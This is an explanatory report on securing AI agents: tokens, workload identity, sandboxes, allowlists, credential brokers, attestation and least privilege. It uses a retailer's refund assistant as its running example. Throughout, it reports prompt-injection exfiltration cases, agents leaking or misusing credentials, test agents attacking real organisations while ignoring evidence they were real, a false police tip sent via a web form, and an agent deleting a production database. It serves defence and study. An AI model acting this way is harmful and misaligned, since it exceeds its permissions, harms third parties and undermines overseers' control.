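The earlier limit of 200 look-ups an hour changes the figures, but the lifetime matters just as much. A thief with the short token could make 200 look-ups. With the long-lived key, the thief could look up every customer in 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, if nobody noticed.

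The ratio of 8,640 describes how long a stolen credential works, not how much damage it does. A thief needs only seconds to make a single fraudulent refund. An attacker who stays on the assistant's machine can copy each new token as it arrives, so short lifetimes mainly help against a thief who gets only one copy, for example from an old log file. They also limit how long a cancelled token can keep working. Many servers check a token's signature and expiry date without asking the issuer whether the token has been cancelled, so they may accept it until it expires, which is at most 15 minutes for a 15-minute token.

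Short access tokens make the assistant dependent on the authorization server. It needs at least 96 tokens a day, and if the server fails for more than 15 minutes, refunds stop. Many authorization servers also issue a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens without involving the manager again. A refresh token can last for weeks or months, so leaving one unprotected removes much of the benefit of short access tokens.

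### Workload identity: proof without a stored secret

If the assistant's program needs a permanent password to obtain its 15-minute tokens, a thief can steal the password instead. Workload identity avoids this by identifying a running program from what the machine can observe about it. The most prominent standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and its best-known implementation is SPIRE.

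An administrator first registers a rule, for example that a process is the refund assistant if it runs under the user name "refunds", from a particular approved software package, on the retailer's order-processing machines. Each machine proves its identity to a central SPIRE server when it starts, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider or a key held in the machine's hardware.

When the assistant's program starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE helper on the same machine, without a password. The helper checks with the operating system which process is connecting, which user is running it and which package it came from. If these details match the rule, the program receives a private key and a certificate containing its name and the matching public key. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires. The keys exist only while the software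 is running, so engineers have no key to paste into a settings file or accidentally publish with the code.

The program can then present its certificate to the authorization server and prove that it holds the private key. If the server does the same, the exchange is called mutual TLS. It extends the encryption that protects ordinary websites, where usually only the site proves its identity.

The certificate is only as reliable as the machine, because an attacker who controls the operating system can make it give false answers to the helper. Workload identity also describes only the program, not the model, its instructions or the text it has just read. If one of the retailer's engineers connects the assistant to a new tool without changing the software package, the certificate carries the same name as before, a problem Kantara calls identity drift. Employees' laptops often lack the central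 registration that SPIFFE needs. NIST says the infrastructure an agent runs on greatly affects how it can be identified, and expects that people will keep running agents on local machines.

### Bearer tokens and sender-constrained tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Ordinary API keys, the fixed keys that software uses to call a service, work the same way. NIST warns that neither proves identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, documents and logs. It also says API keys give broad access without finer limits, which is true of many keys, although some services let the owner restrict them.

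Agents make such leaks more likely because they may give the credential away. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta, a company that sells identity software, of agents on the open-source platform OpenClaw. Researchers asked one agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business. Although nobody had asked for secrets, it entered its entire credential store into a visible field, including passwords, API keys and an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub. Another agent refused to type a token into a chat but then posted a screenshot that showed it. A third handed over an OAuth refresh token and afterwards advised the researchers to cancel it. These are individual cases without failure rates, and Okta sells products that address the problem. They still show that an agent can recognise a risk too late, and they support Okta's advice to keep credentials out of an agent's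 reach.

Agents can also use credentials that nobody gave them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Biometric Update reports that the agents found valid Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another, as well as exploiting software vulnerabilities.

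A sender-constrained token works only if the sender also proves that it holds a private key. One method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The assistant's program creates a key pair and sends the public key to the authorization server, which puts a fingerprint of that key in the token. With every request, the program sends the token and a newly signed note containing the request type, address and time. The order system checks that the signature is valid and that the key matches the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot sign a new note, and an old note is of little use because it is valid for only one address and soon expires. Mutual TLS can serve the same purpose if the token contains a fingerprint of the program's certificate.

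Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared the two kinds of token in a small test system. In a set-up modelled on common practice, a stolen bearer token worked from elsewhere. Their own authorization program tied each token to its holder's workload identity and refused the stolen copy. It also rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens, as any sound signature check should. When they let the attacker present the victim's workload identity too, the stolen token worked. The protection therefore depends on guarding the private key and the process that issues identities.

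The two researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the code. Their test used simplified identities and no live model, so it confirms the logic of the design more than its performance in an ordinary company. They also examined the default settings of four agent frameworks. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in protection against reuse of stolen tokens. MCP's authorization rules offered partial protection, because a token meant for one server should not work at another.

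### Authentication on live MCP servers

Dantuluri and Sundi asked what MCP's rules would fail to cover even if everyone followed them. For evidence of what people do in practice, they cite a May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues. That team searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 addresses that looked like remote MCP servers. A script sent each one the protocol's standard opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered properly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found that one was not an MCP server.

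| Authentication on the 7,973 servers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who could connect to the servers in the first row could use their tools. The figure in that row is a poor measure of how much valuable data is exposed, because most of the unauthenticated servers that the team examined more closely were tests or demonstrations without sensitive content. One exception was a customer-records server that a company had meant to keep internal. It let any visitor query more than 5,000 records with names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

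The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers for nine types of flaw and confirmed at least one in each. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, lets anyone anonymously register a program with any callback address. In the courier example, an attacker could register a program with their own website as the callback address, then send the retailer's manager a link to the consent page. The page is on the courier's genuine site, so her passkey works normally. If she approves, the code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the process and knows the verifier.

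A server could prevent this by accepting only approved callback addresses. Showing the address on the consent page would at least give the manager a chance to notice, but 72 of the 119 servers did not display it. On 81 servers, a program could leave out PKCE or use a weaker version, which exposes users to having a code stolen in transit.

Every tested server had a flaw, but these servers were an unusual group. The tests required automatic registration of programs, which 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised. The researchers removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication, 7 that behaved abnormally and 573 that they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. That left 119, about 5 per cent of the OAuth servers. The selection excluded many servers with tighter controls, and the most common flaw can occur only where automatic registration exists.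 The search engines also missed most servers behind firewalls.

The study has smaller uncertainties as well. It reports 325 flaws in total, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not take over real users' accounts, so they usually confirmed that a weakness existed without completing an attack. Still, nine of the weaknesses received numbers in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and seven of those nine concerned registration.

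OAuth is part of the problem because it is easy to implement incompletely. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP's short history also contributed to the problem. Its first version, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, and OAuth became the required framework for authorization over the web only in March 2025.

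A later audit, *Exposed by Design* (2026), reported an authentication weakness on 380 of 414 servers, or 91.8 per cent. The audit links this figure to the share of servers without OAuth, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 40 per cent. By the audit's standard, about 70 per cent of the servers in the earlier study would count as weak, because a server that requires a fixed key also lacks OAuth. A fixed key is a poor credential for the reasons above, but it keeps out strangers who do not have it.

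### NIST's tenets and token guidelines

In a NIST concept paper published in February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. NIST received more than 600 responses, and more respondents favoured extending existing standards than replacing them. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at Authenticate 2026 that standards are normally much more mature when his group begins this kind of work.

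On 27 October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten tenets with three co-authors. They cover both companies' internal agents and those that consumers use. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they require:

- Every agent has an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
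- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try.
- A record of its actions exists that the agent cannot alter and that reveals tampering.

How strictly an organisation applies the tenets depends on how risky the agent's transactions are, where it runs, and which data and tools it can use. An assistant that drafts replies about delivery times would need them applied less strictly than one that pays out money. Only some of the tenets concern authentication, because NIST intends them to work together. For example, a separate identity for the refund assistant lets the retailer cancel its access, but only if its tokens expire or the order system checks for cancellations.

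NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion by comparing nine standards with eight requirements of their own. In their reading, no single standard meets all eight. For example, SPIFFE ties credentials to a program and replaces its keys automatically, while DPoP only ties a token to its sender. The retailer would have to combine several standards and test how they work together, including the difficult case of tokens passed between agents. NIST plans demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide with example designs. Until those exist, the tenets are more useful as a list of questions for a supplier than as a specification for engineers to build from.

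Advice on tokens is more settled. On 15 September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the report, NIST IR 8587, as joint work with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The government's later advice on incidents during AI training and testing lists the report as a reference. According to FedScoop, the guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers and emphasise verifying tokens, controlling them from issue to expiry, building security into the design, and continuous monitoring.

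The retailer can apply the same ideas, even though it is neither a federal agency nor a cloud provider. Its order system should check each token's issuer, intended recipient and expiry, and someone should be responsible for cancelling the credentials of retired assistants. Monitoring might reveal a token arriving from an unfamiliar network. These measures apply equally to ordinary software, so a company that already manages its tokens well has less to add for agents.

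### A genuine agent can still make the wrong request

Suppose the retailer's refund assistant has its own workload identity, a token issued four minutes ago, and a valid DPoP signature on each request. Someone who has found order number 48213 on a discarded parcel label e-mails, claiming to be the customer and asking for the £40 refund to go to a new bank account. If the model treats the claim as true and the refund tool accepts new account details, the program signs the request and the order system correctly identifies the refund assistant. The thief then receives the money without needing a credential.

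The same can happen without a thief if the model confuses order 48213 with order 48231. Biometric Update reports that Dominic Forrest, the chief technology officer of iProov, raised a related concern at Authenticate 2026 about agents that authenticate with a valid passkey when nobody has verified the specific action they are about to take. iProov sells identity checks and has a commercial interest in the issue, but the problem does not depend on its products.

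With good authentication, the retailer can identify the right agent from the log afterwards and suspend it without locking out a clerk. But a shorter token lifetime would not have prevented either payment, because the assistant would have obtained a new token and sent the same request.

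## Protecting and confining the machine the agent runs on

The refund assistant's proof of identity is only as reliable as the machine that produces it, so the retailer has to protect its machines from attackers. It also has to protect everything else from the agents on those machines, because an agent that makes a mistake or follows a hostile instruction can do damage even if no attacker has compromised its machine.

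The risk from the agent itself is easiest to see on a laptop. Suppose the retailer's engineers maintain the refund program with a coding assistant, an agent that edits files and runs commands on their laptops.

### Protecting the device from attackers

Disk encryption scrambles everything on a computer's storage, using a key that the computer obtains when it starts. A thief who steals an engineer's switched-off laptop cannot read the customer records on it. Once the engineer has logged in, however, the operating system decrypts files for any program running under her account, so encryption does not protect them from malware or a misdirected agent.

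Agent software also needs patching, which means installing fixes for known flaws. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, a project folder contained a settings file with a command to run automatically. Claude Code read this file at start-up, before asking the user whether she trusted the folder, so an attacker's command could run as soon as she opened the project. Anthropic now delays that step until she confirms that she trusts the folder, but the flaw remains on any machine without the update.

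Device-health checks make such precautions a condition of access. Management software on the laptop reports whether encryption is on, whether the operating system is up to date and whether a malware scanner is running. If an engineer's laptop is two months behind on updates, the order system can refuse her administrator login even though her passkey is valid. The report usually comes from the machine it describes, so an attacker with full control of the laptop may be able to falsify it. The checks also cover the laptop's settings rather than how its programs behave, so a laptop can pass all of them while a coding assistant running on it sends customer addresses to a stranger.

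### Keys that cannot leave the chip

An API key, like a bearer token, usually works for anyone who copies it. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit on publicly available models (METR, 2026). METR believes the attackers did not access any sensitive information, but it treated the theft as a near miss.

A security chip prevents this kind of copying. Many laptops and servers have one, such as the Trusted Platform Module in Windows machines or the Secure Enclave in Apple's. The chip generates a private key internally and has no command that reveals it. A program sends the chip data and gets back a signature. If the retailer keeps the private key for the assistant's DPoP signatures in such a chip, a thief who copies the server's entire disk still cannot sign requests from another machine.

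But software on the server can still use the key through the chip. Malware running under the assistant's account can prepare a fraudulent refund request and have the chip sign it, just as the assistant's own program would. The chip has no information about what a signature is for. It still limits the damage, because the attacker can make no new signatures once the retailer removes the malware. With a copied key, the attacker could keep signing requests until someone replaced the key.

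Some devices sign a request only after a person touches a sensor or gives a fingerprint. Malware cannot supply the touch, but it can send its own request when an engineer is expecting one. Most security keys have no screen to show her what she is approving. The refund assistant often works with nobody present, so requiring a person's approval suits administrators' logins better than an agent's routine requests.

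| Where the private key is | Can an attacker copy it? | Can software on the machine use it? | After the retailer removes the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary file | Yes | Yes | A copied key works until someone replaces it |
| In a security chip | No, unless the chip has a flaw | Yes | The attacker can make no new signatures |
| In a chip that requires a touch | No, unless the chip has a flaw | Only when a person touches the sensor | The attacker can make no new signatures |

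### What a coding assistant inherits

Desktop operating systems grant access mainly by user account. When an engineer starts a coding assistant in her own session, the system treats its commands as hers. The assistant may need only the folder that contains the refund program, but it can usually also reach:

- her other files, including any customer records she has downloaded
- stored keys, such as the file that holds her credentials for the company's cloud services
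- her browser's data, including session cookies for the order system, although some browsers make these harder to extract
- internal services that accept any request from her laptop.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how easily an agent can misuse this access. A researcher e-mailed a colleague what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to read the file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The colleague ran the prompt. In 25 repetitions, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

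The 96 per cent figure comes from a single prompt and is not a general failure rate. On a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks by the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports success rates against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1 per cent for single attempts and 5 to 6 per cent after 100 attempts that adapt to its responses. Anthropic says a filter had nothing unusual to detect in the exercise because the instructions came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. It argues that a human contractor would have followed them too, and concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the theft.

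### From a separate account to a single-use machine

The simplest way to confine the coding assistant is to give it its own operating-system account and a copy of the project. If the file permissions are correct, the assistant then can't open the engineer's documents, keys or browser data. It can still connect to the internet and the retailer's internal network, and read files that are open to every account. A flaw in the operating system might also let it become an administrator.

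A sandbox limits what a program, and anything that program starts, can do. Claude Code's sandbox uses features built into macOS and Linux. By default, commands inside it can read files, but they can write only within the project folder and have no network access. In one respect this is weaker than a separate account, because a command can still read the engineer's keys, although it can't send them anywhere without network access.

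Anthropic introduced the sandbox because Claude Code originally asked permission for every command and every file change. Users approved about 93 per cent of the requests and became less attentive as the requests accumulated. The approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84 per cent. This is better evidence that the sandbox is convenient than that it is secure, because it does not measure how many attacks were stopped.

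Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with an open network connection can send out any key it can read. If the network is blocked but the agent can write anywhere, it can change a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run, and so regain network access.

A sandbox may also cover only part of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the one built into Claude Code restricts only shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The agent's file tools and any MCP servers on the laptop run outside it. A separate program can enclose all of these. But if the agent can still write to its own configuration files, it can add a command that runs unconfined the next time the engineer starts Claude Code.

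A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of an operating system that controls files, memory and devices. An attacker who gains full control of the virtual machine must still break through the software that separates it from the real computer. Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because it did not expect office workers to judge whether a shell command was safe. In the original version, the virtual machine could access only Claude's configuration folder and a work folder the user selected. The user's credentials stayed in the laptop's password store, and the virtual machine received a token with limited permissions for each session.

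Anthropic later moved part of the agent back out of the virtual machine, because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Shell commands and code that Claude writes still run inside it. According to Anthropic's support pages, file access in connected folders, web requests and local MCP servers now run directly on the laptop, where the application checks permissions. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code. But if the application's checks contain a mistake, the virtual machine no longer limits the damage from file access, web requests or local MCP servers.

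Confining an agent can also make the device harder to protect from attackers. Many companies run detection software that checks each laptop for signs of a break-in. Anthropic's corporate customers found that this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

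An organisation creates a single-use machine for one task and deletes it when the task ends. Anthropic does something similar when Claude runs code in its chat product, claude.ai. The code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container, a set of processes that the operating system isolates from others, and its files last only for the session. This isolation can be weaker than a virtual machine's, because ordinary containers share the host's kernel. Organisations that need stronger isolation can create a new virtual machine for each task and delete it afterwards.

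If the retailer started a fresh machine for every customer e-mail, a hostile message could not leave behind a file that affected the next reply. The message could still cause a bad refund. The order system runs on a separate machine, so deleting the assistant's machine would not reverse the payment.

### Network allowlists and credential brokers

A network allowlist lists the only destinations a machine may contact. The refund assistant's server needs to reach the model vendor, the order system, the mail service and the authorization server. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, can block connections to everything else. The proxy should run outside the agent's sandbox so the agent cannot change the list.

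An outside researcher showed Anthropic how data could leave Claude Cowork despite a list of permitted addresses. The list included Anthropic's own servers because Cowork has to contact them to reach the model. The attack used a file in the user's work folder that contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

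Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", because permitting a destination permits everything the agent can do there. It changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token, which blocks uploads to anyone else's account. The retailer has a similar problem because its assistant must be able to reach the mail service, which delivers messages to any address.

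Websites that seem read-only often accept input. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while working on sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, used a form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. After finding this and other unintended contacts with live sites, Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations.

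A credential broker is a program that holds credentials outside the agent's sandbox and uses them on the agent's behalf. The refund assistant's surrounding program already keeps its tokens out of the model's context. A coding assistant's tokens must also be kept outside its sandbox, because an agent that can run commands may find a token in a file or in another program's memory.

The web version of Claude Code connects to GitHub through a broker. Inside the sandbox, the agent has a credential that works only with the broker. When the agent submits a change, the broker checks the credential and confirms that the change is going to the permitted branch (the agreed working copy of the code). It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

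Like a security chip, a broker stops an agent from copying a credential but still lets the agent use it. An agent that follows a hostile instruction can therefore submit harmful code to the permitted branch, and the broker will sign in for it. The broker can also read each request and refuse kinds that aren't allowed, which the chip can't do. A retailer that uses a broker for refunds could set it to reject any request to pay a new bank account.

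The broker also holds many credentials in one place and is often custom software. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up across its products, but the proxy it had written itself failed. Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the products, although its account is unusually open about failures. Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the detail and complained that makers rarely document sandboxes thoroughly enough for anyone to know how far to trust them.

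### What attestation can prove

Before the order system gives the assistant's server access, it could use attestation to get evidence that the server is running the approved software. Attestation relies on a security chip. As the server starts, each piece of software computes a fingerprint of the next piece before running it, and the chip adds the fingerprint to a record that software can extend but not rewrite. The order system sends a random number, and the chip signs the record together with that number so that an attacker cannot replay an old signed record. The order system then compares the record with the fingerprints of the approved software.

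If an attacker has replaced the refund program with an altered copy, the fingerprints will not match. This makes attestation stronger than an operating system's report on its own health. But attestation records what the server loaded, so it can miss an attacker who takes over an approved program that is already running.

Attestation also doesn't show what the model will decide. The approved program can load the approved model, which can then comply with an e-mail asking for fifty strangers' addresses, and every fingerprint would still be correct. If the model runs on a vendor's computers, the retailer's chip has no record of it. The vendor could attest its own machines, but that would only show which model is running.

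Christodorescu and colleagues explain the underlying difficulty using the idea of a trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security depends. In ordinary computers these parts behave predictably. For example, once a processor has marked an area of memory as data, it will not run anything stored there as a program. Training a model gives no such guarantee. They recommend checking the model's decisions against reliable outside information, and they suspect that it may be impossible to prove a system secure when it relies on a probabilistic component.

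### Test machines that were not offline

In July 2026, a failure at Anthropic showed that a machine meant to be isolated may not be. The company tests its models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models attacked three real organisations during such exercises. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

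Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). It found six runs in which Claude had attacked outsiders. In four of them, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

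None of the models had to break out of the test environment, because it was already connected to the internet. A single attempt to open a public website from inside it would have revealed the connection before any model started work. Reading a random sample of finished runs would have been a much weaker check. Only six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one.

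Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives further reasons why monitoring missed the problem. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity even when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's own search also missed a set of records, in which Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

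The company also changed its explanation of why the models attacked real systems. In July it had said that Claude believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it reported that Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. A sentence in the prompt about being offline was therefore not an effective backup to the network settings.

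Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Under its new rules, test environments have no internet access by default and can connect only to the model. API keys stay outside the environment, and testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation. Prompts must state what the model is not allowed to do, rather than what it supposedly cannot do. Under official US guidance from October, organisations should similarly confirm that allowlists and permission limits work before they restart an agent after an incident, according to the National Law Review.

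The retailer can test its refund assistant's server with a short script that runs under the assistant's account. The script tries to open a website that is not on the allowlist, read an engineer's folder and copy a credential from the broker. All three attempts should fail. The script should also be able to look up an order, because otherwise a broken connection could be causing the failures. The retailer should repeat the test after every change to the server or the network, since a change may undo a setting that was correct at launch.

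A script like this tests only the escape routes its writer thought of, so Anthropic also asks its testing partners to have the model itself look for a way out before an evaluation begins. It asks them to do this under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

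## Restricted permissions: giving an agent only what its task needs

The refund assistant must be able to reach the order system even if its server is well confined. The damage it can do there depends on which requests the order system accepts from it.

### Least privilege and two related rules

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege has therefore always been a defence against mistakes as well as attackers. It also narrows an investigation. If only the refund assistant and two clerks can issue refunds, the retailer has three accounts to examine when money goes missing.

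Least privilege depends on two of their other rules. The first, fail-safe defaults, means that a system refuses every request unless a rule permits it. Under this rule, the retailer lists what the assistant may do. If it forgets to include order look-ups, the assistant fails on its first e-mail and an engineer corrects the list. Suppose the retailer instead lists what the assistant may not do, and forgets to include changing a customer's bank details. The assistant can then change them, and the gap may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

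The second rule, complete mediation, means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as the agent in the agencies' support-ticket scenario did. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports a wider gap. The agent frameworks it audited limited which tools an agent could use but did not, by default, authorize each call. In such a framework, an assistant with a refund tool can try to refund any order for any amount, and only the order system's own checks can stop it.

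*CreepScope* (2026) points out that a system can check every call and still violate least privilege over time. If the retailer grants the assistant access to order 48213 for one refund and never revokes it, every later look-up of that order passes the check, even though the assistant no longer has a reason to open it.

### The blast radius of the refund assistant

Suppose the retailer first runs the assistant under an administrator account, then replaces it with an account limited to the job.

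| | Administrator account | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records it can read | All 200,000 | One per ticket |
| Largest single refund | No limit | £50 |
| Refunds per day | No limit | 40 |
| Most it can lose in refunds in a day | No fixed limit | £2,000 (40 × £50) |

Like the earlier limits in the order system, the £2,000 limit applies whatever the source of the damage. It doesn't prevent fraud below £50, and the loss grows each day it goes unnoticed. Over a three-day weekend it could reach £6,000. An attacker who uses up the 40 refunds also leaves none for honest customers, so clerks need another way to refund them.

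An attacker may be able to get around the limit on records, because anyone can open a ticket by sending an e-mail. Sending 1,000 e-mails might get the assistant to open 1,000 records. The retailer can reduce this risk by releasing a record only if its e-mail address matches the one on the ticket, and by adding a daily limit. The assistant must also be unable to create tickets itself.

In spring 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The agent could delete this live business data because it had access to a credential with delete permission. Nobody could be expected to notice and intervene that quickly, so only limits set in advance could have prevented or reduced the loss. Without the delete permission, the request would have failed. Backups that the agent's credentials could not delete would have limited the loss to changes made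 since the last backup. A compulsory delay before any deletion took effect would have given staff time to cancel it.

Excess permissions are common in agent software. *SkillScope* (2026) analysed 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. It identified 6,590 (almost 10 per cent) with more privilege than the user's task required. The analysis was automated and will have made some mistakes. Tighter permissions would not stop every attack. Of the eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examined, those on Microsoft Copilot and the coding tool Cursor violated least privilege, but the one on ChatGPT's Operator did not.

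The harm that broad permissions cause in ordinary companies is harder to measure. 1Password, which sells password-management software, surveyed 1,000 staff in 2026, but surveys rely on what people report about themselves and their workplaces. Even if companies with broad permissions reported more incidents, this would not show that the permissions caused them, because those companies might use more agents or keep better records.

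### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role and assigns that role to people or software. The retailer could create a "refund handler" role that can read orders and issue refunds, and give it to both the clerks and the assistant. This is easy to manage, but the role covers every order. If the assistant confuses order 48213 with order 48231, the permission check will still allow the refund.

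Attribute-based access control allows or refuses each request based on facts about the requester, the object and the circumstances. The order system could allow a refund only if the refund assistant requests it, the amount is at most £50, the ticket is open, and the ticket and the order have the same e-mail address. The e-mail check would catch the confusion between the two orders if they belong to different customers. But the decision is only as reliable as the facts it uses, and an attacker may be able to forge a sender's address.

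A capability is an unforgeable permission to act on one object. When the customer's ticket arrives, an ordinary program could match it to order 48213 and issue a permission to refund that order once, up to £40. The assistant has to present this permission to the order system, and no text in an e-mail can make it apply to a different order.

The difficulty with capabilities is choosing the right object beforehand. If a model reads the e-mail and picks the order, an attacker can try to influence its choice. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses a similar problem in coding agents. Its system predicts which permissions a task will need and limits the agent to them before any project files or tool results are available, so hostile text in those files cannot change the limit.

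The retailer can combine all three. A role can determine which tools the assistant has, attributes can limit the amount, and a capability can tie the refund to one order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which least privilege should apply, which would look like this for the refund assistant:

- **Tools:** the assistant has no tool for deleting orders.
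- **Steps:** it can use the refund tool only when the current step requires a refund.
- **Values:** the order number and amount must match the ticket.
- **Data:** a look-up returns the item, price and delivery date, but not the customer's home address.
- **Delegation:** any agent that helps with part of the task receives only the permissions for that part.

The fourth level would prevent the earlier e-mail attack from obtaining the addresses on the last fifty orders. The model might still follow the e-mail's instructions, but it would have no addresses to send.

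### Permissions for a plan that does not exist yet

All these limits require someone to know what the task needs, but an agent often works that out as it goes. Christodorescu and colleagues consider one option for when a user adds a second task, which is to clear the agent's context and work out its permissions again. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned.

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. In their example, an assistant must prepare a report from approved records. It can process those records locally or retrieve a broader set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. If both plans produce an equally good report, the task doesn't require outside access. But the second plan might need every permission it requests, so a check of that plan alone would find nothing excessive.

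They express the better approach as a condition on the plan, which they call π:

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, and Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it to a required quality q. A(π) is the set of permissions plan π needs, and G is the set the agent currently holds. The condition requires choosing a plan that is good enough and needs no permission outside G.

The refund assistant has a similar choice when the customer has forgotten her order number. It could search by surname, which exposes strangers' orders, or ask her for the number in her confirmation e-mail. If G contains only look-ups by order number and replies to customers, only the second plan satisfies the condition, though it takes longer and is more trouble for the customer. When several plans fit within G, Zhou and Zhang would weigh such drawbacks against exposure. If no plan fits, the agent can request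 a specific extra permission, offer a more limited result or ask for clarification.

The agent may need some access just to find out which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing this exploration separately, with narrow permissions, and treating any further access as a new request. The refund assistant could start with permission to check whether an order number exists and receive the order's details only after the number matches the ticket.

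Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. To open order 48213, the assistant could use permission to read either all of that customer's orders or all of today's orders. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that ToolPrivBench, a test of whether agents choose tools with more privilege than they need, discards scenarios where the difference in privilege is ambiguous. Good results on such a test are therefore weak evidence about cases like this one, where the retailer has to decide which exposure matters more.

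### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules, without using a language model. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the values passed to it. For example, a rule might allow the refund tool when the order number is 48213 and the amount is at most £40. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an error message with the reason so that the agent can try another approach.

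However, a language model writes the rules for each task. In the team's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice.

1. The model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. They allow only a search for that e-mail.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent e-mails, posted to the workplace chat service Slack. The model proposes rules that also allow the agent to read e-mail and post messages. Because this expands the agent's permissions, it needs approval.
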